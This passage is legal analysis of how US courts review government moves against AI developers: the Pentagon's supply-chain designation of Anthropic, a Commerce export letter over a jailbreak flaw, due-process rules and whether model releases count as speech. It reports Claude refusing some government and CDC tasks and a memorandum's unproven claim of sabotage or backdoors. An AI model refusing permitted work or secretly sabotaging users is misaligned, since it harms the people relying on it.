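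Agencies must also treat like cases alike or explain why they do not. In *Independent Petroleum Association v. Babbitt* (1996), the D.C. Circuit rejected an Interior Department policy that charged royalties on one kind of payment to gas producers but not on another that was functionally the same. Frazier raised this objection to the June letter, since other companies also sold models with advanced cyber skills. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict those models.

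The government has a good reply in *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958), where the Supreme Court let the FTC stop one maker of car parts from discriminating on price even though its competitors might have been doing the same. Agencies have limited staff and must start somewhere, so judges interfere with their choice of target only if it is a clear abuse. *Moog* is a stronger defense if officials are still investigating competing models than if they have already decided to leave equally dangerous ones alone.

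Finally, the agency's explanation must be genuine. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the answers to protect voting rights. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question from the start and that his staff had looked for an agency to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that his explanation was contrived. A federal judge in New York had reached a similar conclusion about the FDA and emergency contraception in the *Tummino* litigation.

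But the Court also accepted that officials often have political motives and unstated reasons. A judge will not normally overturn a well-supported decision for that alone. The challenger must show a serious mismatch between the reason officials gave and what they did.

### The memorandum against Anthropic

The most detailed application of these rules to an AI developer is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Lin ruled on the section 3252 designation. Hegseth announced the designation on Friday 27 February and formally made it on Tuesday 3 March. The only analysis behind it was a four-page memorandum, dated Monday 2 March, by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. The only earlier assessment in the file was a contractor's report from 26 February, in which Lin found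 no evidence of the risks that Michael described.

Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain "backdoors". Nothing in the record explained how the company could do this. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the military's systems. A deployed model does not change on its own, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it for use.

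The government's reasons then changed. On 17 March Michael told the court under oath that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, covered only the risk that Anthropic would tamper with an update. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Their remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust this particular company.

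Lin concluded that the Pentagon's explanation was implausible, contradicted the evidence and appeared to be a pretext. She did not cite *Chenery*, but the change of reasons would have been a problem under that case too. In court, the government also relied on a press article about a memo in which Amodei had criticised the Pentagon. The government's index dated the article 4 March, the day after the designation, so it could not have been one of Hegseth's reasons.

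Lin compared the designation to Ross's census question. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while Claude's usage restrictions were already in force, and had recorded no supply chain concern before the dispute. Lin also considered Michael's email of 4 March about being "very close" to a deal. Judges deciding an APA claim normally exclude evidence from outside the agency's record, but she admitted the email because the record already suggested bad faith. She added that Anthropic would have won without it.

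She also found two procedural errors. Section 3252 requires the Secretary to determine in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available" and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth repeated the statutory phrase and sent congressional committees six identical letters that discussed no alternatives. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude in the ordinary way, and Anthropic had offered to help with the transition. The government argued that this would not have kept Anthropic out of subcontracts, but Michael had not mentioned that problem in his memorandum.

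The risk assessment also came from the wrong official. Pentagon regulations assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael is the under secretary for research and engineering. He said that a reorganisation had made his office responsible for AI supply chain assessments, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulation, and he did not claim that his colleague was unavailable. The rule's purpose was obvious in this case, because Michael was still bargaining with the company he was assessing.

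The government argued that these errors were harmless. The APA lets courts overlook harmless errors, but Lin applied Ninth Circuit precedent that treats an error as harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the result. The government had written that there was "no doubt" Hegseth was committed to his course. Lin answered that he might still have changed his mind if he had known more. She also refused to assume that Congress would have stayed silent if he had given it the explanation the statute requires.

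### Why the D.C. Circuit disagreed

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the parallel exclusion under section 4713. The court took the Pentagon's reasons largely from an under secretary's memorandum, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), so the evidence in the two cases probably overlapped a good deal.

The majority started from Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had stopped the model from performing tasks for government users more than once. A recent dispute over an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

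Lin had given little weight to what seem to be some of the same incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection.

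The courts' different readings of the two statutes explain much of the disagreement. The D.C. Circuit majority required no hostile motive, so the Pentagon needed to show only that Claude might refuse a task. Lin required a reason to fear covert sabotage, and Claude's open refusals did not provide one.

The Pentagon had also reconsidered the exclusion in June and upheld it. An agency that acted in a hurry can use a second decision like this to answer the company's objections and build a better record. But it must really reconsider, because a new memorandum that only defends the old result may look like another pretext.

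Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agreed with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review just by invoking national security. But Thayer, who had filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, argued that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. His argument is a fairly persuasive reason to buy from someone else, but it gives less support to the claim that Anthropic might secretly sabotage its model.

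### What carries over to a release veto?

Anthropic's victory depended partly on procurement law. Section 3252 itself required Hegseth to rule out less intrusive measures and explain himself to Congress, but another statute might not. *State Farm* would still require officials to consider obvious alternatives, though they might need only a sensible paragraph explaining why repairing the model or limiting it to a list of trusted users was not enough.

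The mistake over the wrong official could recur more easily. Suppose a regulation assigned model testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Secretary acted before the Center's testers reported. A developer could then rely on Lin's reasoning, but not if the procedure appeared only in nonbinding internal guidance.

Outside procurement, the government would lose one of its best arguments. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion in April, it gave weight to the burden of making the military keep a supplier it no longer wanted, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Blocking a release interferes with other people's purchases, so suspending the block would not require the government to buy anything.

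Distrust of a developer is also a weaker reason to block a release than to refuse a purchase. The government told the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic might manipulate its models to undermine the military's use of classified systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A buyer reasonably cares about a supplier's character because it will depend on that supplier later, but a regulator can test a model to decide whether it is dangerous. Trust matters to the regulator if the safeguards depend on the developer's promises, such as promises to monitor users and report attacks, but officials would then need to identify a promise the company had broken or was likely to break.

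A release veto is easier to defend in another respect. Lin noted that the Pentagon could test each version of Claude before installing it and refuse any it disliked. The public cannot control what a hostile user does with a released model, and a developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Officials could reasonably act on weaker evidence if waiting might make the harm irreversible.

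Her points about timing and changing reasons apply to any agency. The government and its supporters gave several explanations for the June letter: foreign military intelligence, the need to secure government networks first, and Anthropic's "recklessness" over the jailbreak. These explanations could be consistent, because a serious flaw could raise all three concerns. But if the APA had applied, Commerce could have relied only on reasons it had on 12 June and recorded at the time.

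Rozenshtein also reported that Hegseth celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. A challenger would cite this as evidence of a grudge, but a judge would probably care much more about Lutnick's motives, since Hegseth did not make the decision.

The quality of the evidence would have been a bigger problem. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, complained that the government had produced no report of an expert evaluation and no public standard for a safe or dangerous model. Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, which opposes AI licensing in general, but this criticism would matter whether or not one supports licensing, because a judge cannot check whether officials applied a standard sensibly if the record contains neither the standard nor the test results.

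### Deference, secrecy and speed

The government would answer that nobody can prove in advance how criminals or spies will use a new model. Courts accept an agency's predictions if the agency explains them. In *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that the permanent storage of certain nuclear waste would not significantly harm the environment. The Court said judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its special expertise, and the behaviour of a frontier model is at least as uncertain as the effects of storing that waste.

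Courts defer even more when national security is involved. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court said that the government need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" before judges give weight to its view of a threat. Lin cited the same case for the principle that security concerns do not justify "abdication of the judicial role". Under both statements, a court can accept an official's estimate that a model would help a hostile intelligence service, but it needs to see some facts behind the estimate. Michael's memorandum failed partly because his main warning was about how Claude worked, and the government later abandoned that warning.

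The best evidence may be classified, and officials can show it to the judge alone. They did so in *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), where the D.C. Circuit upheld the revocation of two Saudi pilots' certificates after reading intelligence that the pilots had not seen. This could help the government a great deal, because the cyber tests and the threshold under Executive Order 14409 are classified. A developer that could not see its own results or a rival's would struggle to show that officials had treated the rival more leniently.

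Even when the government claims that its evidence is secret, officials must have had that evidence when they made the decision, and the judge must be able to read it. In the section 3252 case, the government put the whole administrative record on the public docket, so it could not suggest that its real reasons were secret.

*Biden v. Texas* (2022) is the government's best answer to a charge of prejudgment. The Biden administration wanted to end the "Remain in Mexico" programme, which sent some asylum seekers back to Mexico while American courts considered their cases. After a trial judge rejected the administration's first attempt, the Secretary of Homeland Security again decided to end the programme and gave fuller reasons. The Supreme Court held that his earlier preference did not invalidate the second decision. A President may likewise campaign on keeping powerful models off the market,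 and an agency may begin its review hoping to do so.

Hegseth's lawyers relied on *Texas*. Lin replied that the department in that case had spent six weeks on a question it had already considered once, whereas Michael produced his memorandum one business day after Hegseth's announcement. In an emergency, officials may only have time for a short review. Their legal position would be safer if they blocked the model briefly, recorded the facts they had that day, and then gave technical staff a real chance to recommend lifting the block.

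### A worked example: 60% against 58%

Imagine a statute that lets an agency block models posing an "unreasonable cyber risk". Model A, which its developer has not yet released, solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks. Model B, which a rival already sells, solves 58. The agency blocks A and does nothing about B.

Scores of 60% for model A and 58% for model B on 100 tasks each do not alone justify blocking A and allowing B. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.58 × 0.42/100), or about 7 percentage points, so another set of 100 tasks could easily put B ahead. The agency would need roughly 4,600 tasks per model for a 2-point gap to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even then, it would have to explain why such a small difference made A unreasonably risky and B acceptable.

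Other evidence could save the decision or make it worse:

| What the record contains | Likely result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Only A's score of 60% | The agency loses | It ignored a nearly identical model that attackers can already buy |
| A limit of 59% that the agency justified and adopted before testing A | The agency probably wins | Any cut-off produces near misses |
| A limit of 59% that the agency adopted the day after seeing both scores | The agency probably loses | The limit looks like a device for catching A |
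| A takes over a simulated company network in 8 of 20 attempts, and B in 1 of 20 | The agency probably wins | The models differ in a way the overall scores hid |
| Testers defeat A's safeguards in 30 of 100 attempts, and B's in 2 of 100 | The agency probably wins if it considered a repair | Similar skills can carry different risks |
| The same safeguard results, which officials obtained only after A's developer sued | The agency loses for now | It needs a new decision to use new reasons |
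| An email telling staff to find a problem with A because its developer criticised the President | The agency probably loses, even with a plausible memorandum | The stated reason looks contrived |

If the limit were 50%, both models would exceed it and the agency would need a reason to leave B on sale. It might say that thousands of businesses depend on B, or that it is reviewing B and will decide within a month. The first explanation is reasonable, but if attackers can use B, blocking A may do little for security, and the agency would have to explain what the block achieves. It could perhaps show that A works much faster or costs far less to run.

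Winning might not put A on the market immediately, because a court can send a decision back for a better explanation without cancelling it. Whether it does so depends on how serious the errors are and how much disruption cancellation would cause. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to leave Anthropic's designation in place this way because Hegseth had violated the substance of the statute and the government had shown no harm from more than five months under the preliminary injunction. If the agency in the example had strong evidence about A's safeguards but had explained its decision badly, a judge might leave the block in place while officials rewrote it.

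## What notice and hearing must a developer get?

The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process applies even to export controls, which are exempt from most of the APA. So even if a developer could not challenge the June letter as arbitrary, it could have argued that Commerce should have explained its case and heard a reply before acting. The guarantee protects companies as well as individuals, but not foreign organisations with no property or presence in the United States, so some foreign AI laboratories would have no claim.

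A court first asks whether the government has taken away liberty or property in the constitutional sense. If it has, the court decides what procedure the government owed and whether that procedure had to come before the decision or could follow it. Due process also requires clear standards, as the Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Fox* (2012), where broadcasters challenged indecency findings, but a challenge to unclear standards is a separate claim.

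### Does a release veto take away property?

The Constitution protects property that some other body of law, usually state law, already recognises. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a university did not renew a teacher's one-year contract. The Supreme Court held that he had no property interest in being rehired, because he had only a hope of getting the job and no legal claim to it.

A developer whose model is already on sale has contracts with its customers, and contracts are property. It can also rely on *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon. President Obama ordered it to sell them after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that checks foreign purchases for security risks. The D.C. Circuit rejected the government's argument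 that Ralls had no protected interest because it knew when it bought the companies that the President might undo the deal. Ralls owned the companies, their land rights and their power contracts outright once the purchase closed, and the government could not weaken that ownership by warning that it might interfere later. By the same reasoning, an announcement that the government may withdraw dangerous models would not cancel a developer's rights under its existing contracts.

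The court distinguished *Dames & Moore*, the Iran hostage case, where a company's hold on Iranian assets depended on a Treasury licence that officials could revoke at any time. Lutnick had likewise reserved the right to change his list of approved Mythos 5 users whenever he liked, so an organisation on the list would have struggled to claim a property right to stay there.

The government has two other good arguments. In *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a company's assets are property but that doing business and making a profit are not in themselves property. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), it told a tea importer that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. Commerce could therefore argue that Anthropic's foreign sales had always depended on the government's permission. Anthropic's best answer would be that the letter also forced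 it to stop serving Americans who had already paid.

The property claim is much harder to make for a model that nobody has bought yet. The developer owns the weights and would keep them after a veto, which prevents only their sale or use. It could argue that no federal law requires permission to release a model, so owning one includes the freedom to sell it. The government would reply that the developer has lost only expected profits. JD Supra, a legal publisher, noted that Ralls had a property interest because it had completed its purchase before the review began, whereas most companies go to CFIUS before they close a deal. A developer that submits an unreleased model to the government looks more like those other companies. Signed launch contracts would considerably strengthen its claim. Without them, the question is open, and a developer would be unwise to rely on property alone.

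Customers have a weaker claim to a hearing than the developer does. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), officials cut off federal funding for a nursing home, which meant that many residents would have to move. The Supreme Court held that the residents had no right to a hearing because the government had acted against the home and affected them only indirectly. A customer such as Legion LegalTech might therefore have standing to challenge a veto but no right to be heard before officials imposed it.

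### Does it take away liberty?

A developer can also claim a loss of liberty under a rule called *stigma-plus* if the government damages the developer's reputation and also takes away a legal right. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police had named a man on a flyer of "active shoplifters", and the Supreme Court held that the damage to his reputation did not by itself entitle him to due process. The Court distinguished *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), in which a police chief had posted notices in liquor shops naming a woman as an excessive drinker. Those notices also made it illegal to sell her alcohol for a year, so she had lost a legal right as well as her good name and was entitled to a hearing.

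A company can meet this test if an official label automatically excludes it from government contracts, or if the stigma largely shuts it out of its trade. Two D.C. Circuit decisions from August 2026 show that the choice between these arguments matters. The Pentagon had put DJI, a drone maker, and Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, on a list of "Chinese military companies" without warning them first. Judge Garcia (2026) rejected DJI's due process claim on 14 August in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*. DJI had argued only that the label shut it out of its trade, but by its own account it still led the market despite losing some large customers.

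Four days later, Judge Garcia ruled for Hesai in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). Hesai relied on the exclusion that bars listed companies from selling to the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security, and it did not have to name a contract that it wanted. DJI faced the same exclusion but had forfeited the argument by not developing it on appeal.

A developer challenging an ordinary release veto would probably fail the test that DJI failed, because a company that cannot sell one model can usually sell others. The developer would do better to argue that officials had both damaged its reputation and changed its legal position. The June letter arguably changed Anthropic's legal position, because the company then needed a licence that its rivals did not.

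Disgrace is harder to show, because calling a product dangerous reflects less badly on its maker than calling the maker an adversary, as the Pentagon did. A court might not attribute the harsher words used in June to the government. Rozenshtein quoted David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of putting the sale of its consumer model "over safety", but Sacks had already left his post as White House AI czar. The charge of "recklessness" came from an unnamed official. A formal finding that Anthropic had knowingly ignored a serious flaw would support a much stronger claim of disgrace.

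### What must officials disclose?

If a developer has a protected interest, the court turns to *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The Social Security Administration had stopped George Eldridge's disability payments after telling him its tentative reasons and letting him reply in writing. The Supreme Court held that he was not entitled to an oral hearing before the payments stopped. It weighed three things:

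- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure would produce a mistake, and how much better procedure would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of doing more.

The government would rarely have to give a developer anything like a trial. In *China Telecom v. FCC* (2022), the D.C. Circuit allowed the Federal Communications Commission to rely on written submissions even when revoking a phone company's authority to operate. A developer most needs to see the evidence and have enough time to answer it.

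The leading national security case is *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State*. In 1999 the State Department designated an Iranian opposition group as a terrorist organisation, which blocked any money it held in American banks. The D.C. Circuit (2001) found that a claimed interest in one small bank account was enough to require due process. The court rejected the government's argument that national security excused it from hearing the group first, saying that this confused what officials must disclose with when they must disclose it. Secrecy justified withholding classified evidence from the group and showing it only to the court, but it did not explain why officials could not warn the group, hand over the unclassified evidence and read a written reply before deciding. The court allowed officials to postpone notice only if they showed a "particularized need".

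In *Ralls*, the D.C. Circuit applied the same rule to an order signed by the President. Ralls had met CFIUS officials, answered their questions and given them a presentation, but the court held that this was not enough because Ralls had never seen the unclassified evidence and could only guess what it had to rebut. The President did not have to reveal classified evidence or explain his thinking on sensitive questions.

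Congress had barred courts from reviewing the President's decision to block a purchase, but the judges held that the bar did not clearly cover a constitutional claim about procedure. They did not consider whether the wind farms were a threat. The holding makes *Ralls* especially useful against a veto by the White House, which APA review does not reach, or one under the export statute, which Congress exempted from that review.

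In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit required more of officials who rely on classified evidence. The Treasury froze the assets of an Islamic charity in Oregon in February 2004. Seven months later it issued a press release that gave one of its three eventual reasons. The charity had to guess at the rest, and it wrongly thought that its distribution of Korans was one of them. The court held that the Treasury should have given the charity a timely statement of reasons. Officials could use classified evidence, but they had to consider ways to make its use fairer, such as providing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence. The court recognised that neither would be possible in every case.

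*Hesai* confirms that officials cannot avoid these requirements just by citing national security. The Pentagon argued that companies with advance notice could hide their ties to the Chinese government, for example by moving assets into new firms. Judge Garcia accepted that this danger might justify delaying notice in some cases, but the Pentagon had not explained how a publicly traded company that was already on the list could hide its ties that way. The Pentagon should have given Hesai notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond before making its new decision in October 2024. As in the earlier cases, classified evidence could stay secret.

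The Ninth and D.C. Circuits differ on what happens when officials break these rules. In the Ninth Circuit, the challenger must show that proper procedure could, and plausibly would, have changed the result. The Oregon charity failed to show this and lost. If officials never let a company respond, the D.C. Circuit will not assume that a response would have made no difference. A developer with a strong complaint about secrecy but no obvious rebuttal might therefore prefer to sue in Washington, D.C., despite the D.C. Circuit's narrow approach to export-control claims.

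Even there, winning may do little for a company that needs to move quickly. As it had done for the Iranian group, the D.C. Circuit left Hesai's designation in place while the Pentagon provided the missing procedure. The court ruled 22 months after the October 2024 decision, and by then the Pentagon had listed Hesai again. If a court treated a release veto the same way, the developer would win a chance to argue its case, but its model would stay off the market in the meantime.

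### What a hearing would have told the Pentagon

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied these rules to Anthropic nine days after *Hesai*. She found that the company had a protected liberty interest because the Pentagon had labelled it an adversary and the President's and Hegseth's orders had taken away its right to compete for federal work and to do business with military contractors. She did not decide whether Anthropic had also lost a property interest.

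The government cited later news reports of Anthropic's growing revenue as evidence that the label had done no harm. Lin gave the reports little weight because she had suspended the measures by then. The government also argued that some agencies had been slow to obey the President, but Lin considered what the orders forbade, not how quickly each agency carried them out.

The most important part of the ruling concerns the risk of a mistake. Lin called Under Secretary Michael's warning about mid-operation sabotage a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic "could have readily dispelled". The company could have explained that it has no access that would let it do this, and that it has to train a new model because it cannot send Claude an update as a phone maker would. But Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only during the lawsuit. It had known that officials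 disliked its contract terms, but Lin held that this was no substitute for knowing what they thought it might do.

This example is about as strong as a developer could hope for under the second *Mathews* factor. A short letter and one engineer's reply might have removed the government's main reason for acting, with very little effort. The example also helps a developer in the Ninth Circuit, where it must show that notice would have mattered. Few disputes will be this clear. Two teams of experts can test the same safeguards and disagree in good faith about how dangerous the results are, and a hearing may not settle that.

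The government also argued that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration or sue afterwards. Lin replied that the government needed a strong reason to postpone the hearing and had none. Because the Pentagon decides when to install a new version of Claude, she found that worries about future versions were "not exigent". She also found that the government hadn't shown that secrecy prevented it from giving notice. She accepted that the Pentagon will often be able to use section 3252 without notice, for instance in a real emergency or against a foreign company with no constitutional rights.

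Anthropic also raised due process in the parallel D.C. Circuit case, where the court rejected its constitutional challenges to the section 4713 exclusion in September. Under that statute, a supplier normally gets notice and 30 days to respond, but an agency can postpone notice when national security urgently requires it. The Pentagon had also reconsidered its decision by the time the court ruled. The government will cite the ruling against any developer that demands a hearing, but it gives less support to a release veto that has no procedure.

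### When can officials act first?

Officials can sometimes act before holding a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), coal producers challenged a law that let federal inspectors shut a mine immediately, without a hearing first. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, while accepting that inspectors would sometimes be wrong. It regarded protecting public health and safety as one of the oldest reasons for acting before a hearing.

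The mining law let inspectors use the power only for an immediate danger to the public or for serious and imminent environmental harm. A mine owner could ask for temporary relief, get an answer within five days, and then go to court. An official who relied on *Hodel* to shut off an AI model would have a stronger case under a similar standard and timetable.

A hearing held after the government acts must also be prompt. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The Supreme Court allowed the state to suspend him before a hearing because the test gave it good reason to suspect him. But it held the procedure unconstitutional because he could easily have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it. The June controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, about as long as the trainer's suspension.

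In other cases, the government may act first because a warning would let someone move the property out of reach. *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974) allowed officials to seize a yacht without notice because its owner or user could have sailed it away. The Treasury can freeze a suspected terrorist group's bank account before giving notice for much the same reason. These cases would help the government if a developer could defeat a veto by acting quickly.

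### A model already on sale

Suppose a tester shows officials that people can trick a popular model into writing working cyberattack tools. The government's interest is strongest here because attackers may be using the trick while officials wait for the developer to reply. If the evidence is credible and the developer cannot fix the flaw at once, a court would probably let officials block the model first and hear the developer within days.

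The June letter is a less clear case. According to Sacks, Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the flaw could make a cyber weapon operable. If so, the company had some warning, and the government plausibly faced an emergency.

But *Ralls* suggests that a conversation is not enough if officials withhold the unclassified evidence, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. Calling Anthropic and sending it a copy of the test would have taken minutes. The case for an emergency also looks weaker if Anthropic was right that other public models could find the same flaws.

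Even if Commerce was justified in acting without a hearing on the first night, that would not automatically have justified going without one for the next two weeks. Commerce could describe its talks with Anthropic before the partial clearance of 26 June as a prompt hearing. That description would be more convincing if officials had told the company in writing what they thought was wrong and what would satisfy them. Anthropic's customer contracts would have given it a fairly good claim to a protected interest, so the argument would mostly have been about timing.

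### A model weeks from release

Suppose officials test an unreleased model, decide that it is too dangerous, and want to stop a launch planned for three weeks later. The public doesn't have access to the model yet, so taking a few days to hear the developer would not help attackers. Officials could send the developer their conclusions and the unclassified results, allow a week for a written reply, and still decide before the launch. Executive Order 14409 contemplates up to 30 days of government access before a model reaches even the trusted partners, which should normally leave enough time for this. At the time of *Ralls*, CFIUS had up to 75 days to review a purchase and the President then had 15 days to act, and the court still required notice within that period.

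As in the yacht case, the government's best reason for withholding notice would be that a warning could defeat the order. A developer that heard a veto was coming could release the model early, and if it posted the weights, nobody could recall them. That danger is serious with open weights, but much less likely with a company that volunteered for the review and plans to keep the weights on its own servers. Under *Hesai*, officials would have to explain why they feared an early release from this particular developer. If a statute allowed it, they could also order a short pause and give notice at the same time. CFIUS similarly froze Ralls's wind-farm project while its review continued.

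Officials might also worry that a developer who knew the test could train its next model to score just below the threshold. They could keep the test questions secret and still disclose that the model had, say, broken into 8 of 20 simulated networks. If the result itself was classified, *Al Haramain* would support giving the developer an unclassified summary or showing the result to a representative with a security clearance. The D.C. Circuit has not required either step. Anthropic already has staff who work on classified projects, so using a cleared representative may be more practical for a large AI company than it was for the Oregon charity in *Al Haramain*.

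A developer that turns down a fair chance to reply probably cannot claim later that it was denied a hearing. But under *Ralls*, it gives up that claim only if the government offered an adequate procedure. A private meeting where officials describe their concerns without showing any evidence would probably be inadequate.

The developer's main difficulty is that it may have no right to notice and a hearing. Without customers or signed contracts, it might fail to show a protected interest, and the court would then not consider how easily officials could have given notice. Signing launch contracts before the review ends could strengthen its position, but a contract that depends on government clearance would help much less.

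## Is releasing an AI model protected speech?

A developer with no customers or signed contracts may have no right to a hearing, but it can still bring a First Amendment claim, which does not depend on owning property. It must show that the release veto restricts speech. Courts first decide whether the First Amendment applies, a question lawyers call *coverage*. If it does, they decide whether the government's reasons justify the restriction, so a developer can win on coverage and still lose the case.

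The developer's arguments depend partly on what it releases. A company that posts a model for download releases the weights and usually some source code. Fable's customers received only the model's answers. In either case, the developer can argue that its choices about how the model answers are expression, or that users have a right to read the answers.

### Source code

In the 1990s the federal government required a licence to export encryption software, and posting a program on the internet could count as an export. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him two to one, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to state their ideas precisely and check each other's work. The court then withdrew the opinion so a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but the rehearing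 never took place. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding precedent, though lawyers still cite it.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) offers firmer support. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It held that the First Amendment protects source code and sent the case back for a judge to decide whether the export rules were justified. In June 2026, EFF, a digital-rights group that fought the encryption controls, applied the same "code is speech" principle to export controls on language models.

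The litigation over 3D-printed guns has made that principle less secure. In 2013 the State Department used export rules to make Defense Distributed, a Texas company, take down files for printing a plastic pistol. The Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the restriction in 2016. It prioritized national security and did not decide whether the files were speech. The first Trump administration settled in 2018. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that New Jersey's attorney general then told the company to stop publishing the files, and the state made it a crime to give such files to people without a gun manufacturer's licence.

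On 12 February 2026, the Third Circuit rejected Defense Distributed's challenge to a New Jersey law. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote that the First Amendment can cover code, but only if the use that a law restricts communicates ideas. She rejected the comparison with a musical score, because code can make a machine do something and a score cannot. Under her test, a court considers the kind of code, who is communicating with whom, how people use the code, and for what purpose. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint left out these details, and it had turned down a chance to add them.

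Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code. The ruling does help them in that the court accepted that code can be speech, but companies in the Third Circuit must now prove that their code is speech, which *Junger* let them assume. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". According to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, and as of early December the justices had not decided whether to take the case.

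Mark and Scher concluded in September 2025 that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms developers use to train and run AI models. Engineers write these algorithms in readable languages such as Python, discuss them, and learn similar ones in graduate courses. This argument is persuasive for code that researchers publish. After the Third Circuit's ruling, protection is less certain for a company's private training program, which may communicate little to anyone outside the company.

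Protecting algorithms as speech would also do little to defeat most release vetoes. The June letter did not stop Anthropic from publishing a paper about its training methods, and a developer that sells a closed model usually wants to keep its code secret.

### Model weights

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one and because the numbers serve as instructions to a machine. They compare weights to machine-readable object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in *Bernstein*. But as Krause points out, the *Bernstein* panel expressed no opinion on object code because it had no evidence about how people used it.

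*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) also makes the comparison less useful. Film studios had sued Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, for posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that programmers can communicate through object code as well as source code, but it upheld the ban on posting the program because the law targeted only its ability to decrypt a DVD, which was not speech. A court could likewise accept that weights convey some information but let the government restrict them because they can be used to break into a hospital's network.

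The best argument for protecting weights as speech is that researchers publish them so that others can test a model, study how it works and build on it. In a comment to the Commerce Department that Lawfare describes, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others warned that export controls on weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Under the Third Circuit's test, a university that posts a small model alongside a paper about its inner workings would have a good claim to protection, and a stronger one than a company that releases weights so that businesses can run a coding assistant.

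The government could answer that a thing isn't speech just because people can learn from it. Krause borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr: robbing a bank may be an instructive way to teach bank robbery, but the First Amendment does not protect it. Likewise, a biologist can learn a lot from a virus sample, but mailing the sample to a colleague is not speech. Most model weights seem closer to the virus sample than to Snuffle, so Mark and Scher's conclusion is probably right, though they overstate the precedent for it.

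A developer could avoid this problem by arguing that weights are a tool for producing speech, like a printing press. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a technology trade group, made a similar comparison at a NetCaucus (2026) panel in September. This argument does not require anyone to read the weights, but it works only if the model's output is speech.

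### The developer's choices

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies remove and rank posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does.

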